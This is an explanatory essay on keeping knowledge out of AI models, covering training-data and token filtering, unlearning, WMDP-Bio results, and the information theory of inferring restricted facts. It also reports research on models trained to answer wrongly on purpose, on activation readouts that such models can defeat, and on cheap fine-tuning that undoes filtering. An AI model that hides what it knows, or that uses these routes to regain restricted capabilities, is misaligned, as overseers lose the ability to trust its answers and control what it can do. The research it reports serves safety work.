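# Restricting what an AI system can learn, and why ignorance is hard to guarantee

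## What it means to restrict what an AI system knows

Developers of AI systems sometimes want a system to lack certain knowledge. Suppose a company is building a language model (a program that learns to predict and produce text) for biologists. The model should be able to explain cell division to a student and help a laboratory plan an experiment, but it should not know how to make a virus spread more easily between people. Only a small part of biology is dangerous in this way, but much of the dangerous material appears in ordinary scientific papers, alongside material the company wants the model to learn.

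A system's restricted knowledge is the facts or skills that its developer intends it not to have. Its permitted data is everything it may learn from or read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked on a mild version of restricting knowledge. They wanted models that would do badly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but close to bioweapons work, and still do as well as ever on high-school and college biology.

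Privacy is another reason to restrict what a model knows. European law gives people a "right to be forgotten", which *Memory Undone* (2026) discusses in connection with machine learning, and some developers remove personal data before training, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes for a recent model. Governments also have secrets they would not want a public chatbot to repeat. Finally, a fair test needs a model that has not seen the answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that training corpora are now so large that nobody can reasonably keep test questions out of them. Likewise, a researcher who wants to score a model's forecasts on past elections needs a model that does not know who won.

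The most ambitious aim is to keep a system from modelling some part of the world at all. Kumar and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gave the example of an AI that designs a city's transit network. If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good to human reviewers is decent evidence of a good design, because the AI could not have tailored it to their blind spots. If it does model people, their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant also recognized that such ignorance is hard to maintain, because a transit network is for people and the task itself reveals a lot about them. Yudkowsky (2015) had already posed the general problem in *Epistemic exclusion*, using the example of an AI that predicts everything else well but never models the inside of one particular basement.

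### How a language model comes to know things

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design how a model learns but do not choose what it learns. Most of the difficulty in restricting a model's knowledge comes from this lack of direct control.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with some input text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a probability for every possible next token comes out. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs a huge corpus through the model and scores each prediction. The score is the loss:

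$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token $x_t$ that came next. A token given a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum, and a token given a probability of one in 1,024 adds ten. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Encoding the fact that Paris is the capital of France makes some sentences easier to predict, so the weights move towards values that encode it without anyone instructing the model to learn it. The model learns grammar, arithmetic and virology in the same way.

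A model's loss on a body of text falls as it learns the subject, so researchers can also use loss to measure ignorance. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep a series of models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They scored the models partly by loss, which they wanted to be high on medical articles and low on biology articles. This measure is coarse because loss averages over every token. A model can predict medical prose badly overall and still have learned a particular dosage.

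*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested how often a fact has to appear in training data before a model learns it, by planting invented facts in the corpora of small models (360 million weights each) and then quizzing the models. Accuracy rose quickly over a fact's first 300 or so appearances and levelled off near 1,000 appearances. These results are weak evidence of how few appearances would be enough for a large model.

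A model can't store all of its training text word for word. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate holds for models as large as the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained, with 6.9 billion weights, each could memorise around three gigabytes. Their training text was 550 billion tokens, very roughly two terabytes. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise particular examples until this capacity is full, then begin to generalise, learning patterns that help with many texts. Deleting a document usually leaves its patterns in the training text, because thousands of other documents contain them too.

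Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it mostly to shape behaviour, such as answering questions politely or declining some of them, but it changes the same weights by the same mechanism and can also add knowledge. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, people can fine-tune it long after its release.

The last source of knowledge is the context, the text a model receives while in use, such as the user's question, an attached file or the results of a web search. The context does not change the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. The distinction matters for restriction because a system with a search tool can use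 facts that its weights never held.

### Where a restriction can act

A developer can intervene on the data, on the training process, on the finished weights, or on the context and tools.

A developer can filter the data by finding material about the restricted subject and removing it before pretraining. A less familiar approach is to change the training process. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes methods that steer restricted knowledge into a small group of weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before release. The developer can then keep a complete model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. After training, the remaining option for changing the model itself is unlearning, which alters the weights so that the model loses certain knowledge or at least stops showing it.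 Outside the model, the developer can limit what a search tool fetches and screen the model's inputs and outputs.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is hard to classify. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) treats it as a change to outputs. That seems right because, although refusal training is fine-tuning and alters the model's weights, it leaves the model's knowledge mostly intact.

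Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it, which is a reason to act early, on the data and the training process. But mistakes made at that stage take longer to fix. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months, and a developer who filtered for the wrong things has to do it again, whereas an engineer can change a search tool's blocklist in an afternoon.

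### A password, a science and a skill

The kind of information a developer withholds matters as much as where they withhold it. A randomly chosen password is the easiest to withhold because no other text makes it more predictable. If the developer removes every copy, the model can only guess.

Virology consists of thousands of interdependent facts, and its boundaries are vague. Much smaller topics have the same problem. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) gives the example of making a model forget Harry Potter, which could mean forgetting only his name or also his family and friends. The problem is more acute for hazardous science because, as *Mark, Don't Erase* notes, dangerous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure.

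A capability, such as finding flaws in software, is even harder to restrict, because there may be no separate set of documents that teaches it. A model trained on a lot of code, including bugs that programmers have fixed, and that has learned how programs use memory already has most of the knowledge it needs to find flaws. The same knowledge makes it a useful programming assistant.

Ruis and colleagues have evidence that models learn facts and skills from the corpus in different ways. They took two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents had influenced the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The method approximates how an answer's probability would change if the developer removed a document and trained the model again. For each factual question, the models relied on a mostly separate set of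 documents, and the answer appeared in the 500 most influential ones for 55 per cent of questions in the smaller model and 30 per cent in the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents. Those documents tended to show a procedure, often in code, and the same ones helped with many questions of the same type. The tasks were simple (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations), so extending the finding to hunting for software flaws is an inference, though a natural one. A developer who wants to withhold a fact can look for the pages that state it, but there may be no such pages to find for a procedure spread thinly over millions of them.

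A similar, older example is GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Rathi and Radford recall that it learned some basic French from training on English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase.

O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any exact information.

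### Not knowing, not saying and working it out

A model that answers a question wrongly may lack the knowledge or may only be withholding it, and one that answers correctly may have remembered the answer, worked it out or guessed. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) sort these cases by whether the training data contained the fact and whether the model answered correctly. This requires a model whose whole training corpus is public, so they used the OLMo 2 family. The largest model chose the right option for 80 to 83 per cent of questions about facts from the corpus. It scored about 44 per cent on events from after its release, even though the researchers had removed every question that any of the three models could answer without seeing the options. Some of those correct answers must be informed guesses, which multiple-choice tests make easier. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found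 that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio.

A wrong answer can mean that a model doesn't know the right one or that it is concealing it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing the two. The method reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while answering, at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question. On questions that the model answers correctly and without pressure to hide anything, the activations for right options differ from those for wrong ones in a consistent direction. On a new question, the method takes the option furthest along that direction as the one the model recognises as correct. When Dingeto trained a model to answer wrongly on purpose, the method still identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.30 on questions the model did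 not know and 0.25 for chance. After unlearning, accuracy fell to the level for unknown questions.

The line between "will not" and "cannot" is not entirely clean. A model trained to fool the readout can defeat it, and Dingeto grants that light fine-tuning can bring back some of what unlearning removed. So "cannot" here means only that the model cannot answer, whatever the prompt. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes forgetting in levels. At the lowest level, the model merely stops producing the answers under ordinary prompts. At higher levels, the internal traces are weaker, but partial recovery may still be possible.

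A model can work out the answer to a sum that appears nowhere in its training data. It would be odd to say either that the model had been hiding the answer or that it did not know how to get it. But for a developer who cares about what users can obtain, an answer the model derives is as bad as one it remembers.

### Resistance and guarantee

A developer can hold a restriction to either of two standards. The first is resistance, which is how much data, computation or effort it takes to acquire the restricted knowledge despite the restriction. The second is a guarantee, which is a proof that the knowledge is absent.

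Researchers measure resistance in several ways. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the restricted subject and tracked the test score as the number of steps (single adjustments of the weights) and tokens increased. Their longest attacks used about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens and took some 17 hours on two high-end processors. They say this is not much computation, and they think good text may be the scarcer resource, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Rathi and Radford instead report a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's computation divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the restricted subject. The protein study measures how much computation it takes to recover a lost capability by fine-tuning.

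A slowdown measures how far behind a model is, while a recovery cost measures how much effort it takes to catch up. A model could be very far behind on a subject and still catch up with little effort if it already had the background and only a few pages were missing. All such measurements are also limited because a stronger attack may exist, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge for their own. The least effort that any known attack has needed is therefore only an upper bound on the effort required.

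A guarantee that an AI system lacks certain knowledge would have to cover every attack, including those nobody has tried. It would also have to define which knowledge is meant, whether it applies to the weights alone or to the whole system with its tools, and what an attacker may do. Without a limit on the attacker, no guarantee is possible, because someone with enough text and computing power can teach a model anything.

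Proving that certain examples left no trace in a model does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge they contain. The usual strict definition of unlearning requires a model to end up equivalent to one that never trained on the target examples. But *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* tested a model that had never seen its targets, and it still got some of the answers right by using regularities in the rest of its data. Current methods generally can't prove even that the examples left no trace. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to keep data out of models or remove it afterwards, finds no formal guarantee that the forgetting is genuine. Researchers also work on mathematical proofs of model safety, but Bengio and colleagues report that these do not scale to large models. Yudkowsky allowed that most practical exclusions might only need to be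 good enough, and resistance is the standard for judging whether they are.

### Five routes for restricted knowledge

Restricted knowledge can reach a system by any of these routes, alone or together:

1. The developer's filter misses some documents that contain it, and the model learns from them.
2. Permitted facts correlate with the restricted fact, so a model that has learned them can predict it.
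3. Several sources that reveal little singly add up to knowledge that none of them contains.
4. The model has enough general skill to reason its way to the answer with no source that addresses it.
5. Someone supplies the material after training, through a document, a search tool or further fine-tuning.

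## Filtering the training data and what slips through

Filtering the training data is the most direct way to keep a model ignorant, and the main obstacle is volume. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) had to sort about 410 million web documents, too many for people to read, so software decided which to remove. Such software misses some restricted documents and discards some harmless ones. The model's ignorance then depends on how many restricted documents get through and how much it can learn from them.

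### A filter for hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to bioweapons work, which specialists had collected for an earlier project. They used an existing language model to pick out scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text, then to check each term again for its relevance to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its appearances in a labelled set of papers were in hazardous papers. The final list had 6,178 terms. Some are as specific as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola), but the list also includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so a single match is weak evidence that a document is hazardous.

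The filter therefore acts only on documents that contain at least two of the terms. About 92 per cent of the corpus had fewer and went straight into training after a simple text search, which takes almost no computation. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled texts to estimate how likely a document is to be hazardous. They set the threshold very low, discarding a whole document if any part of it had an estimated probability of about 1 per cent or more.

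The paper's two main models were trained mostly on data filtered by the keyword list alone, rather than by the full pipeline. In the main corpus of 500 billion tokens, the list removed 8.42 per cent of documents. The models differed only in how the last 50 billion tokens, a richer mix with more science, were filtered. For these, the "strong filter" again removed every document the list flagged, 9.36 per cent of the total, while the "weak filter" kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared and removed 4.96 per cent.

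The whole filtering pipeline added only 0.83 per cent to the computation used for training, even with the classifier reviewing flagged documents in both stages. Testing a filter is more expensive, because each version requires training a new model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did this several times, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

### What the filtered models still knew

Their main test was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 1,273 questions with four options each. One is about which viral vectors (viruses that researchers use to carry genes) work in both dividing and non-dividing cells. The researchers excluded 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, without the question. They also ran a harder version that never shows the model the options together. Instead, they calculated the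 probability the model gave to each answer separately and took the highest.

| Model | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Answers scored separately (1,076 questions) | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25 per cent. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version of the test, and they lost almost nothing on general tests. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Part of this margin is probably test-taking skill, since the filtered models scored 49 and 57 per cent on the guessable questions that the researchers had set aside. Hazardous documents that the filter missed and ordinary biology knowledge might also explain some of it, but the scores don't show how much each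 contributed.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the scores. The questions come from the same collection of papers as the keywords, so the filter had an unusually good description of its target. The researchers also trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50 per cent on the full benchmark, which left fairly little knowledge for the filter to prevent.

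### Ten thousand steps

Filtering should withstand tampering better than safeguards added after training, because the weights contain no hidden knowledge for an attacker to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous papers themselves for 10,000 steps. Most earlier safeguards for open-weight models had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models improved, but they were still well below the unfiltered model at the end of the attack.

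The filtered models also knew no more hazardous biology after thousands of steps of fine-tuning on unrelated text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's activations when the restricted subject comes up, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than merely failing to show it.

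The researchers themselves doubted that 10,000 steps was enough. They argue that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run several thousand, and that the extra steps cost very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later estimated that a single attack takes about ten hours on one high-end processor and costs roughly $50. They conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. That may be a little low, because the filtered models had not fully caught up when the $50 attack ended. But even at ten times the price, computing costs would stop very few people. The remaining obstacle is the scarcity of good hazardous text that O'Brien and colleagues pointed to. Their filtered models could also answer questions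 from a passage that someone placed in the context, without any fine-tuning.

### Counting the errors

A filter's recall is the share of restricted documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it removes that were actually restricted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision for the *Deep Ignorance* classifier.

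Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents and 1 per cent of them, or one million, are restricted. A filter with those figures catches 980,000 and misses the rest:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.98) = 20{,}000 \text{ restricted documents left in}$$

The 980,000 that it catches are only 44 per cent of what it removes:

$$\frac{980{,}000}{0.44} - 980{,}000 \approx 1{,}250{,}000 \text{ harmless documents thrown out}$$

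The real filter probably did worse on both counts. O'Brien and colleagues report the two figures for the keyword list, not the classifier, and measured them on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were restricted. Precision falls when restricted documents are rarer, because the filter then has many more harmless documents to flag by mistake. In the actual corpus, the list flagged 8.42 per cent of documents. The classifier rated only about 0.94 per cent as more likely than not to be hazardous, so the 1 per cent in the example is a reasonable guess. On that guess, only about one in nine of the removed documents was restricted. In a corpus of 100 million documents, the list would discard more than seven million harmless ones to catch the 980,000 restricted ones.

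The recall figure is doubtful for a different reason. The keyword list had already flagged every web page in the test set, so the test could not count as a miss a forum post that explains a hazardous technique in plain words, using none of the 6,178 terms. The researchers knew that their labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and news articles to make the training set more varied. This helps the classifier but does not show how many unusual documents the keyword list let through.

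A developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make a strong filter if the developer sets it to remove anything faintly suspicious. A large enough model can then learn most of the removed harmless material from the text that remains. But the model will be somewhat worse at everything, which a developer competing on quality will be reluctant to accept.

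Better labels would not remove every error, because the developer wants to remove text that teaches a subject and the classifier recognises text about it, which is not always the same text. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a model's grasp of a subject without mentioning it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) likewise describes filtering as a proxy for what a model will eventually learn. This may partly explain why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

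### Filtering by the token

Removing whole documents wastes useful text. One of the texts that Rathi and Radford labelled is about a water-saving greenhouse and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter must either keep or discard the whole article. They instead filter individual tokens, so the model learns from the rest of the article but not from that sentence.

They used medicine as a stand-in because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any dangerous skill worth removing. Small models do learn medicine, and biology, which they wanted to preserve, is close enough to medicine that collateral damage would show up there.

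Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. To get labelled examples, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that often match recognisable topics. They found 600 medical features in an existing model and marked a token as medical when at least two of them were unusually strong. They also marked neighbouring tokens with any medical signal, so that a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would be filtered as a unit. Labelling a whole corpus this way would take far too much computation, so they trained a much smaller classifier on the results and used that instead.

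Once the medical tokens are labelled, there are two ways to filter them. Loss masking keeps them in the text as context for later words but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal excludes them from the loss too, and replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model never receives it as input. Masking keeps sentences readable, but the model may still learn something about medical words from having them in its input. Removal avoids this risk but leaves gaps in the text.

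Rathi and Radford compared the methods by compute slowdown. If a filtered model needs 1,000 units of computation to reach a loss on medical text that an unfiltered model reaches with 100, the slowdown is 10. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

That second number is easy to misread because loss falls more and more slowly as computation grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to an enormous ratio of computation. It does not mean that the model has one seven-thousandth as much medical knowledge, or that an attacker needs 7,000 times the usual effort to teach it medicine. But the other tests also indicate that filtering reduced medical knowledge. Filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On everyday health questions, the token-filtered models were correct at most about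 a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences.

A developer may still want a filtered model to recognise the restricted subject so that it can decline questions about it. Token removal helped with this, which the researchers did not expect. After a short course of refusal training, models trained with token removal declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and seldom declined others. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models were separating words they had trained on from words they had not, which is easier than judging whether a question is medical.

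### Learning from traces

Researchers have known for years that a small amount of leftover text can teach a model a lot. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) showed that such leakage was common. Supposedly English corpora contained hundreds of millions of non-English tokens, even where these made up less than 1 per cent of the text, and models did better in a language when more of it had slipped in.

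Removing individual texts can also fail. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found passages that a model could complete word for word, removed them from the corpus and trained the model again. The new model could still complete some of them, because near-copies and short overlapping fragments had stayed in the corpus and were enough for the model to rebuild those passages.

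In recent controlled experiments, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. They varied the share of Spanish stories that the filter missed, and found that the models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few got through. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they deliberately corrupted their medical labels. The first few errors did the most damage, and further errors had less and less effect.

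At the other extreme, a filter can miss half of the material it targets. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to keep models from learning virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured the result as a compute ratio, the inverse of compute slowdown. A ratio of 1 means the model has learned as much as an unfiltered one, and a ratio near 0 means it has learned almost nothing. When only half of the training data had labels, the filtered model reached a ratio of 0.85 on the restricted subjects, so removing half of the material had set it back by only 15 per cent of its training.

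So a filter's recall is a poor predictor of what a model won't know. If 15,000 documents state a fact, a filter with 98 per cent recall leaves about 300 of them, assuming its misses are spread evenly. The small models in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* had learned much of what they would learn about a planted fact after roughly that many appearances. A fact stated in only 50 documents would survive in just one. Filtering should therefore work better on obscure knowledge than on knowledge that people repeat often, though developers have less reason to restrict the latter.

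### Does filtering weaken as models grow?

Larger models learn more from each example, so Shilov and colleagues infer that even small amounts of mislabelled text could give a large model dangerous capabilities, and that filtering may get weaker as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) provides some indirect support. It studied filters that remove low-quality text, not dangerous text, and found that large models with enough training could learn useful information even from very noisy data. Such models might also learn from the dangerous text that a safety filter misses.

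So far, though, most measurements of filtering itself show a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown increased with every increase in model size. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that the larger ones fell further behind on restricted subjects while keeping up on everything else. They suspect that a small model loses little to filtering because it mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model would also learn what is specific to virology, and for that it needs virology texts.

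The protein study found the same trend in models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened from the smallest size (8 million weights) to the largest (3 billion). But the filtered models also got better at viral proteins as they grew. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, they improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models. This partly reconciles the two sides, because a filter can become more effective relative to an unfiltered model of the same size while the filtered model's knowledge keeps rising. For a developer worried about what users can do, how much the filtered model knows matters more than the gap.

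The average also hid large differences between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest filtered model's drop in performance in one test. The filter barely changed predictions about mutations in influenza and its relatives. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, and the filter could only remove skill that the model would otherwise have acquired.

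The evidence is more mixed on whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. In the protein study, larger models needed more computation and more tokens to recover, though even the largest needed less than $80 of processor time. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to recover. Glarou and Jaggi, who filtered medical documents out of the training data of four models, found that size made hardly any difference. Their smallest model, with 113 million weights, needed 130,000 tokens of medical papers to match its unfiltered counterpart's loss on such papers, and the largest, with about a billion weights, needed 100,000, which is about the length of one novel.

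This differs so much from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* at least partly because the studies used different stopping points. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered model that had not specialised in medical papers either. A model can improve a lot on that measure by picking up the papers' style and common vocabulary, whereas answering WMDP-Bio questions requires particular facts. Comparisons with unlearning vary for similar reasons. Document filtering took more than ten times as much fine-tuning to undo as the best alternatives in *Deep Ignorance*, about six and a half times as much as unlearning for Shilov and colleagues, and only one and a half times as much for Rathi and Radford.

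Glarou and Jaggi also used the medical text that the filter removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on this text, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting it. In the largest model, this raised the amount of text needed for recovery from 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, and the benefit grew with model size. Two million tokens is still very little text, but the result suggests that developers can do more during pretraining than filter the data.

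None of these experiments settles the dispute about scale. The fear is that a very capable model will learn a dangerous skill from a handful of missed documents, and the largest filtered model in any of them had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The experiments also used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as medicine, Lisp, viral proteins and facts related to bioweapons work. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they allow that the trend could reverse in larger models. The evidence suggests that filtering improves with scale over the range researchers have measured, but it provides little basis for predictions about models a hundred times larger.

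### What developers disclose

The companies that train the largest models could answer many of these questions, but they publish little. The most informative result comes from Anthropic, where Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on what was left. They tested filtering on the dangerous material itself rather than a stand-in. Measured against random guessing, accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent while useful capabilities held up, a worthwhile reduction that still left the models far from ignorant.

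OpenAI has disclosed less. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company wrote that it had filtered its open-weight model's training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and partly because of copyright. O'Brien and colleagues looked through several developers' public statements about filtering and found none that said precisely what the developer had removed, how much, how, or how well the filtering had worked.

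Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. The protein study notes that the training data of Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and that the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. A category of virus is easier to filter out than an idea because biological databases already label each sequence with its source organism.

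AI developers' disclosures about filtering in late 2026 are uneven. Moonshot, a Chinese company, said in October that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November, describes the removal of duplicate text, sexual content and sensitive personal data. It defers filters for specific harms to future training runs.

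## Why permitted facts reveal restricted ones

Even a perfect filter would remove only the documents that state a restricted fact, and would leave permitted facts that correlate with it. Suppose a company runs many laboratories, half of which handle dangerous pathogens, and a developer wants a model not to know which ones. The developer deletes every document that identifies them but keeps the laboratories' job adverts, because none of them mentions pathogens. Some adverts ask for an unusual vaccination, and most of these come from the pathogen laboratories, so a model that has learned from the adverts can make a good guess about whether a laboratory handles pathogens.

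### How much one fact reveals about another

Information theory measures the value of such a clue in bits. It starts from entropy, written $H(Y)$, which is the uncertainty about $Y$ before any clue arrives. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, characterises entropy as the lowest average loss that any predictor of $Y$ can reach, using the same logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models. For an attribute that is equally likely to be present or absent, it is one bit. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the predictor knows $X$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

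$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Let $Y$ be whether a laboratory handles pathogens and $X$ whether its advert asks for the vaccination. Suppose that $X$ matches $Y$ 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of laboratory. Then:

$$H(Y) = 1$$

$$H(Y \mid X) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

$$I(X;Y) \approx 1 - 0.47 = 0.53$$

One advert therefore supplies slightly more than half of the missing bit. The information a clue provides does not rise in proportion to its accuracy. A clue that matches 60 per cent of the time provides only about 0.03 bits, while one that matches 99 per cent of the time provides about 0.92. A developer might reasonably ignore the 60 per cent clue unless someone combines it with others.

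Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when a few secrets leak completely. A clue that settles the question for one laboratory in a hundred, and is useless for the rest, carries only 0.01 bits.

Mutual information is also symmetrical, so $I(X;Y)$ equals $I(Y;X)$. If a laboratory's adverts help to predict what it handles, then knowing what it handles helps to predict its adverts. Training therefore favours models that infer the restricted attribute, even though no document states it. A model that has inferred it from one document will predict the laboratory's next document a little better, which lowers the loss.

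Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, observed something like this in a small experiment. They generated sequences of symbols from tables giving the probability that each symbol follows another, then showed a model each table with some parts missing and trained it to predict the sequence. The model first learned to use the parts it could see. Later it learned to estimate the missing parts from the symbols that had already appeared, and its final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both. The model had therefore learned a skill, estimation, that the program generating the data never used.

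### What processing can and cannot add

The data-processing inequality limits this kind of inference. Nothing a model computes from a source can carry more information about $Y$ than the source does. If a laboratory's advert carries 0.53 bits about what the laboratory handles, no model, however capable, can get more than 0.53 bits from it. If every copy of a randomly chosen password is gone, the limit is zero because the remaining sources carry no information about the password.

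Information that is useless to one model may be useful to the next, and the data-processing inequality does not rule this out. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so by the standard definition both carry the same information about the message's subject. But a human reader can learn a great deal from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted text. Xu and colleagues therefore define a measure of usable information, which counts only what a particular class of predictors can extract. Processing can increase usable information, so the inequality does not apply to it.

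Even if today's models cannot extract a restricted fact from the permitted data, a more capable model may be able to, because the amount of usable information in the data depends on the model. The total information the data contains about the fact limits what any model can extract, but developers can seldom calculate this limit because they would need to know the joint probabilities of everything in the corpus.

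Standard information theory also fails to account for some knowledge. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Everything it learned follows from the rules of chess, which fit on a page, and a short training procedure, so by the usual definitions it gained almost no information. A developer should therefore take little reassurance from low mutual information when a model could compute the restricted knowledge.

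### The basement and the number 333

Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty without the mathematics in his article on epistemic exclusion. He defined an exclusion as a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or restricts it to a kind of model that is less accurate than it could be. He added that an AI that can reflect on itself and change should also not want to model that part.

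Yudkowsky's example of keeping an AI from modeling a basement is difficult because most facts are linked to many others. A freezer in the basement raises the electricity bill, for instance, and a leak makes the floor above damp. Yudkowsky expected that many simple attempts at exclusion would produce an AI with a stand-in that was not technically a model of the basement but played the same role. The AI might track a quantity for "unexplained electricity use" that rose and fell with the freezer's consumption. If the developer found and deleted this quantity, the AI's predictions of the bill would get worse, and further training would tend to produce a replacement.

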